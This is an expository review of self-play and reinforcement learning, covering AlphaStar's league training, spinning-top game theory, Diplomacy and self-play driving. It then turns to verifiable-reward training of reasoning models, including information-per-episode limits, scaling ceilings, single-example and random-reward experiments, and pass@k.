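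In StarCraft II, players gather resources, construct buildings and armies, and try to destroy all the opponent's buildings. They see only what their own units can see. A game lasts about ten minutes and involves thousands of actions, each chosen from about $10^{26}$ possibilities. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) describes AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the game. Its main reward was 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss.

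As in Go, every StarCraft II match automatically produced an exact reward. The difficulty was finding new strategies. Suppose a policy has learned to fight with ground units. Building aircraft takes a long, precise sequence of actions, and a player who builds them but uses them badly does worse than before. Random variation will almost never produce both the whole sequence and skilled use of the aircraft, so training pushes the policy back to ground units.

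DeepMind used human games to get round this. It first trained AlphaStar to imitate 971,000 recorded games by players in the top 22%. During reinforcement learning, it penalised AlphaStar for moving away from the policy it had learned by imitation. It also sampled strategies from human games, such as the order of a player's first 20 buildings and units, and sometimes gave AlphaStar extra reward for following them.

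Vinyals and colleagues measured the effect of each step in a smaller experiment, with one map and one match-up:

| Use of human games | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| None | 149 |
| Imitation only, without reinforcement learning | 936 |
| Reinforcement learning that starts from imitation | 1,020 |
| The same, with the penalty | 1,400 |
| The same, with the penalty and sampled human strategies | 1,540 |

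On this scale, a bot that does nothing has a rating of 0, and the game's own "very easy" bot has 418, which pure self-play did not reach. When training started from imitation, reinforcement learning added only 84 points without the penalty that kept the policy close to human play. Human data therefore helped a great deal in runs of $10^{10}$ steps, but these runs don't show that self-play from scratch would fail with any amount of compute.

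### The league

StarCraft II also has many strategies that beat one another in circles, so DeepMind replaced the single opponent with a league. The league contained agents in training and frozen copies of their earlier versions. An agent $A$ met a frozen opponent $B$ with probability

$$\frac{f(P[A\text{ beats }B])}{\sum_{C} f(P[A\text{ beats }C])},\qquad f(x)=(1-x)^p$$

where the sum runs over all candidate opponents and $p$ controls how strongly the choice favours hard ones. Suppose $p=2$ and the agent beats three old opponents in 95%, 80% and 50% of games. It will then play them in about 1%, 14% and 85% of its matches. Fictitious self-play would divide the matches equally and waste many on opponents that the agent already beats. For agents that were struggling, the league used $f(x)=x(1-x)$ instead, which favours opponents of about equal strength.

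The league had three types of agent. Main agents were the ones DeepMind wanted to make strong. They played 35% of their games against the current main agents, 50% against past members of the league, and 15% against past main exploiters and old versions that they could no longer beat. Main exploiters trained only to beat the main agents. League exploiters looked for strategies that would beat every player in the league. Exploiters didn't need to be good in general, because they were there to expose weaknesses for the main agents to fix. DeepMind regularly reset the main exploiters, and sometimes the league exploiters, to the imitation policy so that they would find different weaknesses.

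Vinyals and colleagues compared ways of choosing opponents in the same small setting, without exploiters:

| Opponents | Elo rating | Lowest win rate against any past version |
|---|---|---|
| All past versions equally | 1,143 | 69% |
| Past versions, favouring hard ones | 1,273 | 70% |
| Latest version only | 1,519 | 46% |
| Half latest, half past versions favouring hard ones | 1,540 | 71% |

Agents trained by naive self-play had almost as high an Elo rating as those trained by the best method, but they typically lost more games than they won against at least one of their own past versions. Elo ratings alone would not have revealed this weakness. Adding main exploiters raised the main agents' rating from 1,540 to 1,693, and adding league exploiters raised it to 1,824.

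The full league trained 12 agents for 44 days, each on 32 third-generation TPUs, and produced almost 900 frozen players. Nine of the 12 were exploiters, so about three quarters of this hardware was used to find weaknesses in other agents. The final agents rated above 99.8% of ranked human players, while an agent trained only by imitation rated above 84%. But the human opponents played under blind conditions and had no chance to study AlphaStar. As Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge, the matches do not directly measure how easily an opponent could exploit AlphaStar through repeated play. Wang and colleagues used repeated play to beat KataGo.

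### The spinning top

*Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) offers an explanation for why AlphaZero became superhuman with one opponent while AlphaStar needed hundreds. The paper arranges all of a game's possible strategies by strength, with the strongest at the top. The width at each height represents how many strategies of similar strength beat one another in cycles. The paper proposes that games people enjoy are shaped like a spinning top. The bottom is narrow because few strategies lose to everything. The middle is wide because it contains many styles, each with its own counter. The top is narrow because skill matters more than style there.

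Games like Go can provably contain enormous cycles of strategies, in which each strategy beats the next and the last beats the first. Suppose each strategy starts by spelling out an identity number with its stones, on its own half of the board. Each player reads the other's number and looks up in a shared table who should win, and the loser resigns. The table can contain any pattern of results, including one long cycle. Go players can exchange about 1,000 bits in this way while either player can still win, so Go contains a cycle of at least $2^{1000}$ strategies. These strategies are weak and no person would use them, but there are far too many for a training run to cover.

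A population of opponents can still be enough. In a simplified version of the theory, strategies form layers. Each strategy beats everything in the layers below, and cycles occur only within a layer. Training keeps a population of fixed size and repeatedly replaces one member with a new strategy that beats every current member. Czarnecki and colleagues show that this process reaches the top under one of two conditions:

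- If the strongest member is above the widest layer, the population must be at least as large as the layer that member is in.
- If every member is below the widest layer, the population must be at least as large as the widest layer.

For example, suppose a layer consists of three strategies that behave like rock, paper and scissors. A population of one can cycle through them forever, but once a population contains all three, no strategy in the layer beats them all, so the next one has to come from a higher layer.

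The theory implies that a learner that starts strong needs fewer opponents. Search, a suitable network or imitation of experts can place the learner above the widest part, where the layers are smaller. Human games and a large league can therefore partly substitute for each other. But developers cannot use the theory to calculate how large the league should be, because measuring the layers would require working through the entire game tree, which would be enough to solve the game.

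Czarnecki and colleagues tested the idea on simplified versions of real games, each built from about 1,000 sampled strategies. Small populations cycled through strategies without settling on the best one, but populations above a critical size reached it in almost every game. In the Disc game, an artificial game made entirely of cycles, no population size helped.

The cyclic attack on KataGo appears to conflict with this account, but KataGo may be lower on the spinning top than its results against people suggest. The samples also came from ordinary search programs, some set to lose on purpose, and included no adversary trained to beat one particular opponent, so they could have missed this kind of cycle.

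### Later games with hidden information

Two later Stratego programs suggest that hidden information does not by itself make human data necessary. In Stratego, players secretly arrange their pieces and must work out what the opponent's pieces are. *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) introduced DeepNash, a DeepMind program that learned by self-play without search. Its training method is designed to approximate an equilibrium instead of finding the best response to the latest copy of itself. DeepNash ranked third among players on the Gravon games platform, according to *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024). In 2025, Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues reported a Stratego program that played well above the level of top humans and cost only a few thousand dollars to train.

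Generals.io is a real-time strategy game much simpler than StarCraft II, though players still see only part of the map. Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, used plain policy-gradient self-play with only a win-or-lose reward. After seven days of training on four graphics processors, the program beat the two strongest human players by 189 games to 67 and 32 to 18. Its simulator can run more than 40 million frames a second on one processor. With that much experience, the program can explore far more than AlphaStar could, and the game requires less exploration.

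### Diplomacy and the problem of shared conventions

Diplomacy takes place on a map of Europe before the First World War. Seven players write their orders in secret and reveal them at the same time. An attack usually needs support from another unit, which may belong to another player, so players who never cooperate tend to lose. In the "no-press" version, players cannot send messages and have to signal their intentions through their moves.

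With more than two players, an equilibrium strategy no longer protects the player who uses it. In an equilibrium, no player can gain by being the only one to change strategy, but a player can still do worse if two opponents change together or if the others are playing a different equilibrium.

Choosing which side of the road to drive on shows the second problem. Suppose two drivers each earn 1 if both keep left or both keep right, and lose 1 otherwise. Both conventions are equilibria. An agent trained by self-play from a random start will settle on one of them and score perfectly against copies of itself, but half the time it will have learned the side that local drivers don't use.

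Bakhtin and colleagues at Meta found something similar in Diplomacy with DORA, an agent that learned without human games (*No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, 2021). DORA reached superhuman strength in a two-player version, but in the full seven-player game its strategy was incompatible with that of agents whose training had started from human games. Both versions had the same rules for moving and fighting, so the most likely cause is the number of players. More compute would not necessarily help, because a better-trained copy can follow the same incompatible conventions more consistently.

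The researchers' later program, Diplodocus, used human games as an anchor. The basic idea is to maximise expected reward minus a penalty for moving away from $\tau$, a policy that imitates people. For a single decision, the best policy is then

$$\pi(a)\propto\tau(a)\,e^{Q(a)/\lambda}$$

where $Q(a)$ is the expected reward of action $a$ and $\lambda$ is the strength of the anchor. Suppose people choose move A 90% of the time and move B 10% of the time, and B is worth 0.1 more. At $\lambda=0.1$, the program chooses B 23% of the time. At $\lambda=0.01$, it chooses B almost always. Self-play can therefore correct moves that are clearly bad, while human habits settle the choice between moves of similar value.

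*Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022) reports a 200-game tournament with 62 human participants, from beginners to experts. Two versions of its agent, Diplodocus, scored higher on average than everyone else who played more than two games, and they ranked first and third by Elo. Human data helped DeepMind's AlphaStar find good strategies in StarCraft II. In Diplomacy, the program also learned from human data which of several workable conventions its opponents would follow, which it could not have discovered through self-play.

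### Driving without human demonstrations

Drivers compete for space but share an interest in avoiding crashes. In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (2025), Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues at Apple trained a driving policy entirely against copies of itself. Their simulator, Gigaflow, places up to 150 road users on one of eight synthetic maps and gives each a random starting point and destination. One network with six million parameters controls them all, including lorries, cyclists and pedestrians.

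The full run covered 1.6 billion km, or about 9,500 years of driving. It took less than ten days on eight graphics processors and would cost less than $8,000 at the researchers' quoted rate of under $5 per million km. Most of the driving was uneventful, such as going straight between junctions, and produced almost no learning signal. The training program therefore discarded up to 80% of the samples and kept those in which an action was clearly better or worse than expected.

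In simulated driving, the amount of experience limited what the cars learned. In one test, several motorway lanes had to merge into one. After $10^8$ steps of training, the cars left their lanes and crashed, and after $10^{10}$ they sometimes merged from the far lane. After $10^{11}$ steps, they all got through reliably. Many other skills needed between $10^{11}$ and $10^{12}$ steps.

The researchers then tested the policy on three standard driving benchmarks, CARLA, nuPlan and Waymax, without further training. It beat the best earlier systems on all three, although each of those specialized in one benchmark. In Waymax it had 187 collisions in 44,097 scenarios, and the researchers judged only five of the collisions to be both avoidable and the policy's fault. In nuPlan it had 15 collisions in 1,118 scenarios, and they blamed none of them on the policy.

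The scenarios in nuPlan and Waymax come from recordings of real traffic, but simple driving rules control the other cars. These tests therefore show that the policy can cope with unfamiliar maps and drivers, but they are weaker evidence that it can coordinate with people.

In a separate simulation, the policy drove more than 3 million km between incidents. For comparison, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues cite about 829,000 km per police-reported crash for drivers in the United States. The figures are not equivalent because every other road user in the simulation was a copy of the policy with its settings adjusted to favour safety.

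### The hand-written reward

Driving has no winner, so the researchers had to write the reward themselves. An agent earns reward for reaching its destination and for staying centred in its lane and aligned with it. It is penalised for collisions, running red lights or stop signs, and excessive acceleration or jerk (sudden changes in acceleration). Each agent has its own random weights for these terms, so some drive cautiously and a few are willing to drive against the traffic. Agents can't see each other's weights, so each has to learn to cope with all these driving styles.

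Cusumano-Towner and colleagues call this reward minimalistic. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, describe it as nine individually tuned terms and consider such tuning laborious and brittle. They trained a policy with a much simpler reward: 1 for reaching the destination, −1 for a collision or leaving the road, and 0 otherwise. To supply the missing conventions, they added a penalty for departing from a policy that imitates a small sample of human driving, much like the anchor in Diplomacy. They then placed each policy among cars that replayed recorded human journeys:

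| Training | Human driving used | At-fault collisions | Left the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 30 minutes | 12.5% | 16.8% |
| Imitation | 52 days | 1.6% | 1.1% |
| Self-play | None | 2.1% | 0.6% |
| Self-play with anchor | 30 minutes | 0.7% | 1.4% |
| Self-play with anchor | 3 hours | 0.6% | 1.2% |

Adding 30 minutes of human driving data to self-play cut at-fault collisions by about two thirds, and 30 hours did no better than three hours. Those 30 minutes are tiny next to the 63 years of simulated driving in the same run. However, the policies anchored to human driving left the road more often than those trained by pure self-play. The 30 minutes also don't include all the human input, since the road maps, starting positions and destinations came from recorded traffic. The replayed cars cannot react, so a policy that would have forced a real driver to brake could be recorded as causing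 a collision, and one that relied on other drivers' courtesy would receive none.

Researchers disagree about whether to anchor driving policies to human behaviour. *TerraZero* (2026) argues that imitation losses tie the policy to recorded behaviour and restrict exploration. *SHRED* (2026) also does without demonstrations, and gives cars, pedestrians and cyclists separate rewards and rules of motion. *SPACeR* (2025) does use an anchor, a large model of human driving, because policies that only maximise reward may behave unpredictably around people.

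Gigaflow's performance has also been difficult to match. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) followed its broad approach with open software, but the resulting policies performed worse than the original. Most of this work also gives the policy a ready-made list of nearby cars and lanes instead of camera images. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) is an early attempt to train from images, and it uses a method based on imitation instead of reinforcement learning so that training needs less experience.

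### What should self-play optimise?

In a 2025 Latent Space interview, *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations*, Brown, now at OpenAI, argued that self-play breaks down beyond Go and chess because it is unclear what it should optimise outside two-player zero-sum games. In a zero-sum game, self-play naturally aims for a strategy that nobody can beat, which is also what the designer wants. In other games, training may still settle on a stable strategy, but nothing ensures that the strategy is useful beyond play with the learner's own copies.

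Gigaflow may look like a counterexample, because self-play produced a capable driver even though driving is not zero-sum. Interconnects, a newsletter that interviewed one of Gigaflow's developers, suggests that training one network in every role optimises "a sort of global utility" for the whole population. This is only loosely true, because each agent's reward depends on its own journey and collisions, and not on delays to other drivers. But since all the cars share a network, an agent that learns to force its way through gaps will meet others doing the same, which probably discourages the worst behaviour.

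The driving results counter part of Brown's argument by showing that self-play can produce useful skill outside zero-sum games, at least where the players' interests mostly coincide. But people still decided what self-play should optimise. Gigaflow's designers wrote lanes, traffic lights and stop signs into the reward, and Cornelisse and colleagues took the missing conventions from recorded driving. Both approaches took little effort because traffic has a written code and millions of people follow it every day.

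The same question arises when a proposer sets problems for a solver. Under a zero-sum reward, the proposer would gain whenever the solver failed, most easily by setting impossible or pointless problems, such as multiplying two enormous numbers by hand. The designer therefore has to define what makes a problem good, because that can't be determined from which role wins.

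## Reasoning models: how much a right-or-wrong reward teaches per unit of compute

Go programs and simulated cars learned from experience that took little compute to generate. A language model learning mathematics by trial and error may write 10,000 tokens before it finds out whether its answer was right. Reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains language models this way, on problems whose answers a verifier can mark right or wrong. It produced the "reasoning models", which write out a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer. Their reward can be nearly as exact as in Go, but they get very little feedback for the compute used, and researchers disagree about how much that matters.

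### DeepSeek-R1

OpenAI announced its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024 but published little about the training. The Chinese company DeepSeek described its method when it released DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025. The simplest version to follow is R1-Zero, which went straight from pre-training to reinforcement learning. In pre-training, the first stage of building a language model, the model learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text.

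In each training cycle, the model writes a group of answers to one problem, and a program scores each answer right or wrong. The program compares the final answer with a stored one if the problem is mathematical, or runs the code on tests if it is a programming problem. GRPO then uses these scores to update the model. Nobody shows the model a worked solution or marks its intermediate steps.

RLVR in this form is not self-play, because the problems and stored answers come from outside and the model supplies only the attempts. According to *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025), R1-Zero's reinforcement learning took 100,000 hours on H800 graphics processors, or 3.75% of its pre-training compute. During training, R1-Zero's answers grew from about 500 tokens to about 9,000, although its developers did nothing to lengthen them.

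### At most one bit per episode

A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Toby Ord's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) uses bits to compare RLVR with pre-training.

Pre-training gives the model the correct next token after every prediction. Picking one token from a vocabulary of 50,000 to 100,000 takes about 16 bits, so that is the most a single prediction can teach. Once the model has learned how common each token is, the limit falls to about 11 bits. Ord estimates that it is about 3 bits for most of pre-training, because the preceding text makes the next token fairly predictable. As a rough check, he assumes that GPT-4 has $10^{12}$ parameters, which can store about $3\times10^{13}$ bits, and that it was trained on $10^{13}$ tokens. Dividing the storage by the number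 of tokens also gives about 3 bits per token.

With a right-or-wrong reward, an episode supplies at most one bit of information. DeepSeek-R1 used about 12,000 tokens per problem on the AIME, an American mathematics competition, and its May 2025 update used about 23,000. For an episode of 10,000 tokens, the limit is 0.0001 bits per token, a thirty-thousandth of the figure for pre-training. Ord guesses that a software task that takes a person an hour or two may need a million tokens, in which case pre-training would supply 3 million times as much information per token. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) points out that the gap is even wider per unit of computing time, because a model has to write its answer one token at a time but can process existing text in parallel.

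An episode supplies a full bit only if success is a toss-up. At a solve rate of $p$, the average information in a verdict is the entropy

$$H(p)=-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

At a success rate of $p=0.5$, a right-or-wrong reward carries exactly 1 bit per attempt. At $p=0.01$, a success carries 6.64 bits because it is unexpected, but it happens only once in 100 attempts. Each failure carries just 0.0145 bits because it is expected. The average is $0.01\times6.64+0.99\times0.0145$, or about 0.08 bits per attempt.

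The table compares what the model learns from the verdict with what it would learn from seeing the right answer. If only one answer is right, seeing it would give the model $-\log_2 p$ bits.

| Solve rate | Bits from a verdict | Bits from seeing the answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.47 | 0.15 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| 0.1 | 0.47 | 3.3 |
| 0.01 | 0.08 | 6.6 |
| 0.001 | 0.01 | 10.0 |

At high solve rates, a right-or-wrong reward is more informative than a demonstration, because the model already assigns the right answer a high probability. When the model rarely succeeds, the reward provides almost no information, while a demonstration provides a great deal. RLVR therefore needs a starting model that already succeeds fairly often. In Go, self-play kept the win rate near one half automatically, and AlphaGo Zero also learned from its search, which has no counterpart in standard GRPO.

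### Why a few bits might be enough

Ord's figures are upper limits on the information available, and a model may absorb much less than the limit in either kind of training, so he doesn't claim that RLVR learns a million times more slowly than pre-training. A reward for partial success could carry more than one bit, though he doubts that a model could extract more than a few useful bits from it. The bits also differ in value, because whether an attempt succeeded is almost always relevant to the task, while much of what pre-training teaches is useless, such as the exact wording of a hasty comment on a discussion board.

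*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency*, which its author labels speculative, uses this last point to explain how RLVR can produce strong gains in as few as ten updates, which would be impossible if bits per token were all that mattered. Pre-training spreads its information over everything that helps to predict text, so the small part relevant to a given task is hard to separate from the rest, whereas a right-or-wrong verdict concerns only the task. As evidence, the essay compares two ways of training on the same text. Training a model to imitate its own successful answers token by token supplies far more bits than the verdicts do, but according to the essay, it works less well in practice than policy gradients.

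On this account, RLVR can make a small change very precisely but cannot teach anything that takes many bits, such as a language. Developers therefore first give the model "mid-training", an extra round of next-token prediction on text that resembles the intended tasks. Mid-training raises the solve rate enough for right-or-wrong verdicts to carry information, and it leaves less for reinforcement learning to teach.

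Ord starts from the same premise but expects RLVR to teach narrow skills in depth, with less of the unplanned improvement in other skills that came with each larger round of pre-training. He cites DeepMind's work on Atari games as a precedent, where training on one game usually made it harder to learn another.

### Does the shortage of information flatten the curve?

A fixed loss of efficiency would not make progress slow down. Suppose performance in pre-training is some function $f(\log C)$ of compute $C$, and reinforcement learning needs $k$ times as much compute for the same result. Its curve is then

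$$f(\log C-\log k)$$

which is the same curve moved to the right. Even with $k$ at 10,000, each further tenfold increase in compute buys as much improvement as it would have in pre-training. The slope becomes shallower only if training yields less and less information per unit of compute as it goes on.

As answers get longer, the model learns less per unit of compute. If answer length grows in proportion to the number of training steps, as it roughly did for R1-Zero, total compute grows with the square of that number. A hundred times as much compute then allows only ten times as many steps. If performance rises with the logarithm of the number of steps, its slope against the logarithm of compute is half what it would be with answers of constant length. Right-or-wrong verdicts also become less informative as solve rates approach 1. Developers can counter both effects by limiting answer length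 and replacing problems the model has mastered.

In published charts, accuracy appears to rise slowly with the compute used for reinforcement learning. *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (Ord, 2025) compares two charts from OpenAI's announcement of o1, which plot accuracy on the AIME against training compute and against inference compute, the amount used to answer. A hundredfold increase in inference compute raised accuracy from about 20% to 80%, while the same increase in training compute raised it only from about 33% to 66%. Since the training slope is about half the inference slope, Ord estimates that reinforcement learning needs a 10,000-fold increase in compute to match the gain from a hundredfold increase in inference compute. In a later chart covering o1 and its successor o3, accuracy rose from 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase in training compute, which is consistent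 with this estimate.

Developers could make such increases because they started from almost nothing. If reinforcement learning grows from 1% to 10% of the compute used for pre-training, the total rises by only 9%. Once the two are equal, another tenfold increase in reinforcement learning multiplies the total by 5.5. xAI's chart at the launch of Grok 4 in July 2025 suggested that the company was already using as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pre-training.

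Ord also estimates that matching the step from one GPT generation to the next would take a millionfold increase in reinforcement learning. This estimate is much less secure, because it assumes that 100 times more pre-training is worth 1,000 times more inference. Ord cites Jones's work on Hex, among other evidence, for that figure, and then squares it to get a million. But in Jones's work, 10 times as much training was worth 15 times as much search, so 100 times as much training would be worth 225 times as much search. Squaring 225 gives about 50,000.

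The research institute Epoch AI replied to Ord in *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (February 2026). It accepts that longer answers account for much of the benefit of reinforcement learning, but considers his data limited because he read his slopes from a handful of points on charts without absolute scales. The slope also depends on the training algorithm, and OpenAI had little reason to economise on reinforcement learning while it was a small part of total costs. Epoch AI expects the cost of long answers to be temporary, since the price of reaching a given level of ability has fallen by very roughly 5 to 10 times a year.

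### Curves with a ceiling

Khatri and colleagues measured the curves directly, in experiments that used more than 400,000 GPU-hours. Most of these trained a model with 8 billion parameters on a set of about 53,000 mathematics problems. The researchers held back 1,000 problems and measured the average solve rate on them as training went on. They fitted the results with

$$R_C-R_0=\frac{A-R_0}{1+(C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

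$R_0$ is the solve rate at the start, $R_C$ is the rate after compute $C$, and $A$ is the ceiling that the curve approaches. $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the compute at which the run has made half the gain from $R_0$ to $A$, and $B$ controls how steep the curve is. With $B=2$, close to the value for the researchers' best recipe, a run has made 10% of that gain at a third of $C_{\text{mid}}$ and 90% at three times $C_{\text{mid}}$. Using ten times as much compute after that can add at most the remaining 10%.

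The formula, fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of the largest run, closely predicted the next 50,000. Ord likewise takes o1's straight line to be the middle of an S-shaped curve, so its slope doesn't indicate how close the ceiling is.

The ceiling depended on how the researchers trained the model. In one comparison, calculating the network's final layer at higher numerical precision raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61, because the programs that generate answers and the programs that learn from them had been computing slightly different probabilities for the same answers. Longer answers and larger batches also raised it. Dropping problems once the model had solved them in at least 90% of attempts helped too, as the entropy formula would suggest. Generating more answers per problem made almost no difference when the total number of answers stayed the same. Many other popular refinements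 mainly changed how fast a run approached its ceiling.

Llama-4 Scout, a larger model that combines 16 expert networks, had a much higher performance ceiling than the 8-billion-parameter model. It surpassed the smaller model's final performance with a sixth of its reinforcement-learning compute.

These are the best available measurements of compute as a limit in RLVR. More compute alone raises performance on the steep part of the curve but hardly does so near the top. The measurements are less informative about what sets the ceiling, because longer runs reused the same problems, and none of the main comparisons increased the number of problems while holding the model and the recipe fixed. A shortage of problems could therefore explain part of the ceiling.

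### Training on a single problem

The number of training problems can be very small. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small mathematics model from Alibaba, on one problem, repeated to fill every batch. Its accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 competition-style problems, rose from 36.0% to 73.6%, the same as after training on 1,209 problems that included that one. Its average accuracy over six mathematics benchmarks rose from 17.6% to 35.7% with one problem and 35.9% with 1,209.

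Another problem that worked well asks for the wind speed that produces a given pressure on a sail. The last step is to take the cube root of 2,048, which is about 12.70. The untrained model could already do most of the problem, and it answered 12.7 or 12.70 in 58% of attempts. The stored answer was 12.8, so the verifier rewarded a slightly wrong number, yet accuracy on MATH500 reached 74.0%. The model can't have learned much mathematics from this problem. It probably learned to use what it knew more reliably and to present its answers in a form that the verifier accepts.

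Wang and colleagues' other experiments support this. They normally add a small bonus for varied output, called an entropy bonus. Training on the sail problem with different parts of the method gave these results:

| Training signal | MATH500 |
|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 36.0% |
| Entropy bonus only, no reward | 63.4% |
| Reward only | 71.8% |
| Full method, stored answer 12.8 | 74.8% |
| Full method, stored answer 4 | 57.0% |
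| Full method, stored answer 929725 | 64.4% |

When the stored answer was 929725, the model never produced it and so never earned a reward, but still gained 28 points. The model did sometimes produce the answer 4, so with that as the stored answer it learned to give it, and did worse than with no reward.

A single training problem was enough to replace a data set, but it did not save compute. Each training step sampled 1,024 attempts, so a run of 1,400 steps used about 1.4 million. Accuracy on the training problem approached 100% within 100 steps, while accuracy on the test problems kept rising for more than a thousand steps. Late in the run, the model's answers to the training problem turned into multilingual gibberish around a correct calculation, but its answers to other problems stayed readable.

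The result depends on the starting model. Training on one problem raised Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct's average by only 1.5 points, and training on all 1,209 raised it by 2.3. In a model that had already learned from DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, one problem added 6.9 points and 16 problems added 10.5. The supply of tasks did not limit the small Qwen model at this stage, but it mattered more for a model that had already made the easy gains.

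The experiments provide mixed evidence on Ord's prediction about breadth. On ARC-Easy, a test of school science questions, training on one geometry problem raised accuracy from 48.0% to 55.8%, but training on the 1,209 problems lowered it to 42.2%. *One Sample to Rule Them All* (2026) reports that training on a single mathematics problem can improve results in physics, chemistry and biology, and that a problem designed to combine several disciplines works better than a natural one. These gains probably come from general habits of answering, since a single problem could not teach much chemistry.

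### Training on random rewards

*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review, reports that random rewards raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Only 7.7 points of the ordinary gain therefore required a verifier with access to the correct answers. This is surprising because, when scores are random, the advantage of any answer is zero on average, and the updates should cancel out over many attempts.

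The effect was much weaker in other models. Llama and OLMo2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, improved little or got worse. The Qwen model's gains also largely disappeared on the 2025 AIME, whose problems appeared after the model's release. *Checking the Checkers* sets out three competing explanations.

Clipping is one reason random updates tend to strengthen whatever the model already prefers. PPO and GRPO use it to limit how far a token's probability can move in one round, often to about 20% either way. A token with a probability of 0.9 can't rise by 20%, because probabilities stop at 1, so the limit never blocks its increases but does block large decreases. For a rare token, the limit blocks both large increases and large decreases. Qwen2.5-Math already prefers reasoning in the style of computer code, so random updates tend to strengthen that style.

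Another explanation is contamination, meaning that the test problems were in the model's pre-training data. A model that has memorised the answers may need little training to produce them. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct the rest for 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On an uncontaminated benchmark, only correct rewards produced stable gains.

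The third explanation is the strength of the starting model. Its proponents calculate that the bias from clipping is too small to carry a useful signal, and they find gains in models outside the Qwen family. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) reports that clipped training on random rewards mainly changes how varied a model's output is. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained a version of OLMo-2 with random rewards on strings of random tokens. The results differed sharply depending on whether the string came with an instruction to solve a maths problem, as they did for Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. The instruction seems to bring out useful behaviour, which some of the random updates then reinforce.

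The studies used different prompts, models and clipping rules, so they don't settle which explanation is right. But they show that a higher score after RLVR is weak evidence that the reward taught the model anything, especially on a benchmark older than the model. A run with random rewards on the same model and problems is an easy way to measure how much of the gain depends on correct verdicts. Rewards that a model computes from its own answers, covered in a later section, need the same check.

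### Thirteen parameters

Another way to measure what RLVR teaches is to limit how much the model can store. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, froze a Qwen model with 7.6 billion parameters and trained only a tiny adjustment to it. For each weight matrix $W$ in the network, the adjusted version is

$$W'=W+U\Sigma\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{u}v_iP_i\Big)V^{\top}$$

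$U$, $\Sigma$ and $V$ come from a standard decomposition of $W$ that picks out its strongest directions, and the $P_i$ are fixed random matrices. Only the numbers $v_i$ change during training. If all the model's weight matrices share the same $v_i$, the whole adjustment can consist of a handful of numbers. Thirteen 16-bit numbers take up 26 bytes.

The researchers trained this model with GRPO on 8,523 hard mathematics problems and averaged its accuracy over six benchmarks:

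| Trained parameters | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0 | 40.3% |
| 13 | 50.1% |
| 196 | 53.2% |
| 7.6 billion (all) | 55.2% |

Training only 13 parameters produced about two thirds of the gain from training the whole model, and training 196 produced 87%. (The first and last rows come from an earlier paper by other researchers, so small differences in testing may affect the shares.) Three passes through the problems, with eight attempts at each problem, produced about 205,000 verdicts. Thirteen parameters can hold 208 bits, or about one for every thousand verdicts. Most of the improvement fitted into a tiny fraction of the information in the reward, so the amount of that information did not limit this run.

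Morris and colleagues also compared reinforcement learning with imitation of written solutions on GSM8K's grade-school math problems. With 13 parameters, reinforcement learning reached 91% and imitation 83%. With 120, the scores were 95% and 84%. The researchers explain the gap much as *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* does. A written solution doesn't indicate which of its features matter, so a model that imitates it has to store the incidental ones too. When a model makes many attempts of its own, the useful features occur more often in the successful ones and the rest average out.

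The comparison has some weaknesses. The solutions used for imitation were not the model's own, which Morris and colleagues acknowledge may matter. They also give two starting scores for the 7-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, 76% in the text and 88.2% in a table, so training 13 parameters with reinforcement learning may have added 15 points or fewer than 4. Llama models needed about ten times as many trained parameters as Qwen models to perform equally well, which may again be because Qwen's pre-training data included similar problems.

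If 26 bytes can produce most of the gain, the knowledge was probably in the model already. Morris and colleagues suggest that training may mainly change the style of the answers, for example by making them longer. They tested only mathematics, and a skill further from the model's existing knowledge might need far more bits.

### New abilities or better reliability?

If RLVR only brings out what a model can already do, more right-or-wrong rewards or compute won't take it past the limits of the starting model. Researchers test this with pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. Pass@1 measures how reliably the model solves problems, while pass@k with a large $k$ measures how many it can solve at all.

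Reinforcement learning can raise pass@1, the share of problems solved in a single attempt, while lowering pass@256, the share solved at least once in 256 attempts. Suppose half the problems in a test are easy and half are hard. Before training, the model solves the easy ones in 40% of attempts and the hard ones in 2%. Training raises the rate on easy problems to 95% but lowers the rate on hard ones to 0.1%, because the model now rarely tries anything but its most common methods. Pass@1 rises from 21% to 48%. Pass@256 falls from over 99% to about 61%, since 256 attempts at 2% almost always include a success and 256 attempts at 0.1% usually don't.

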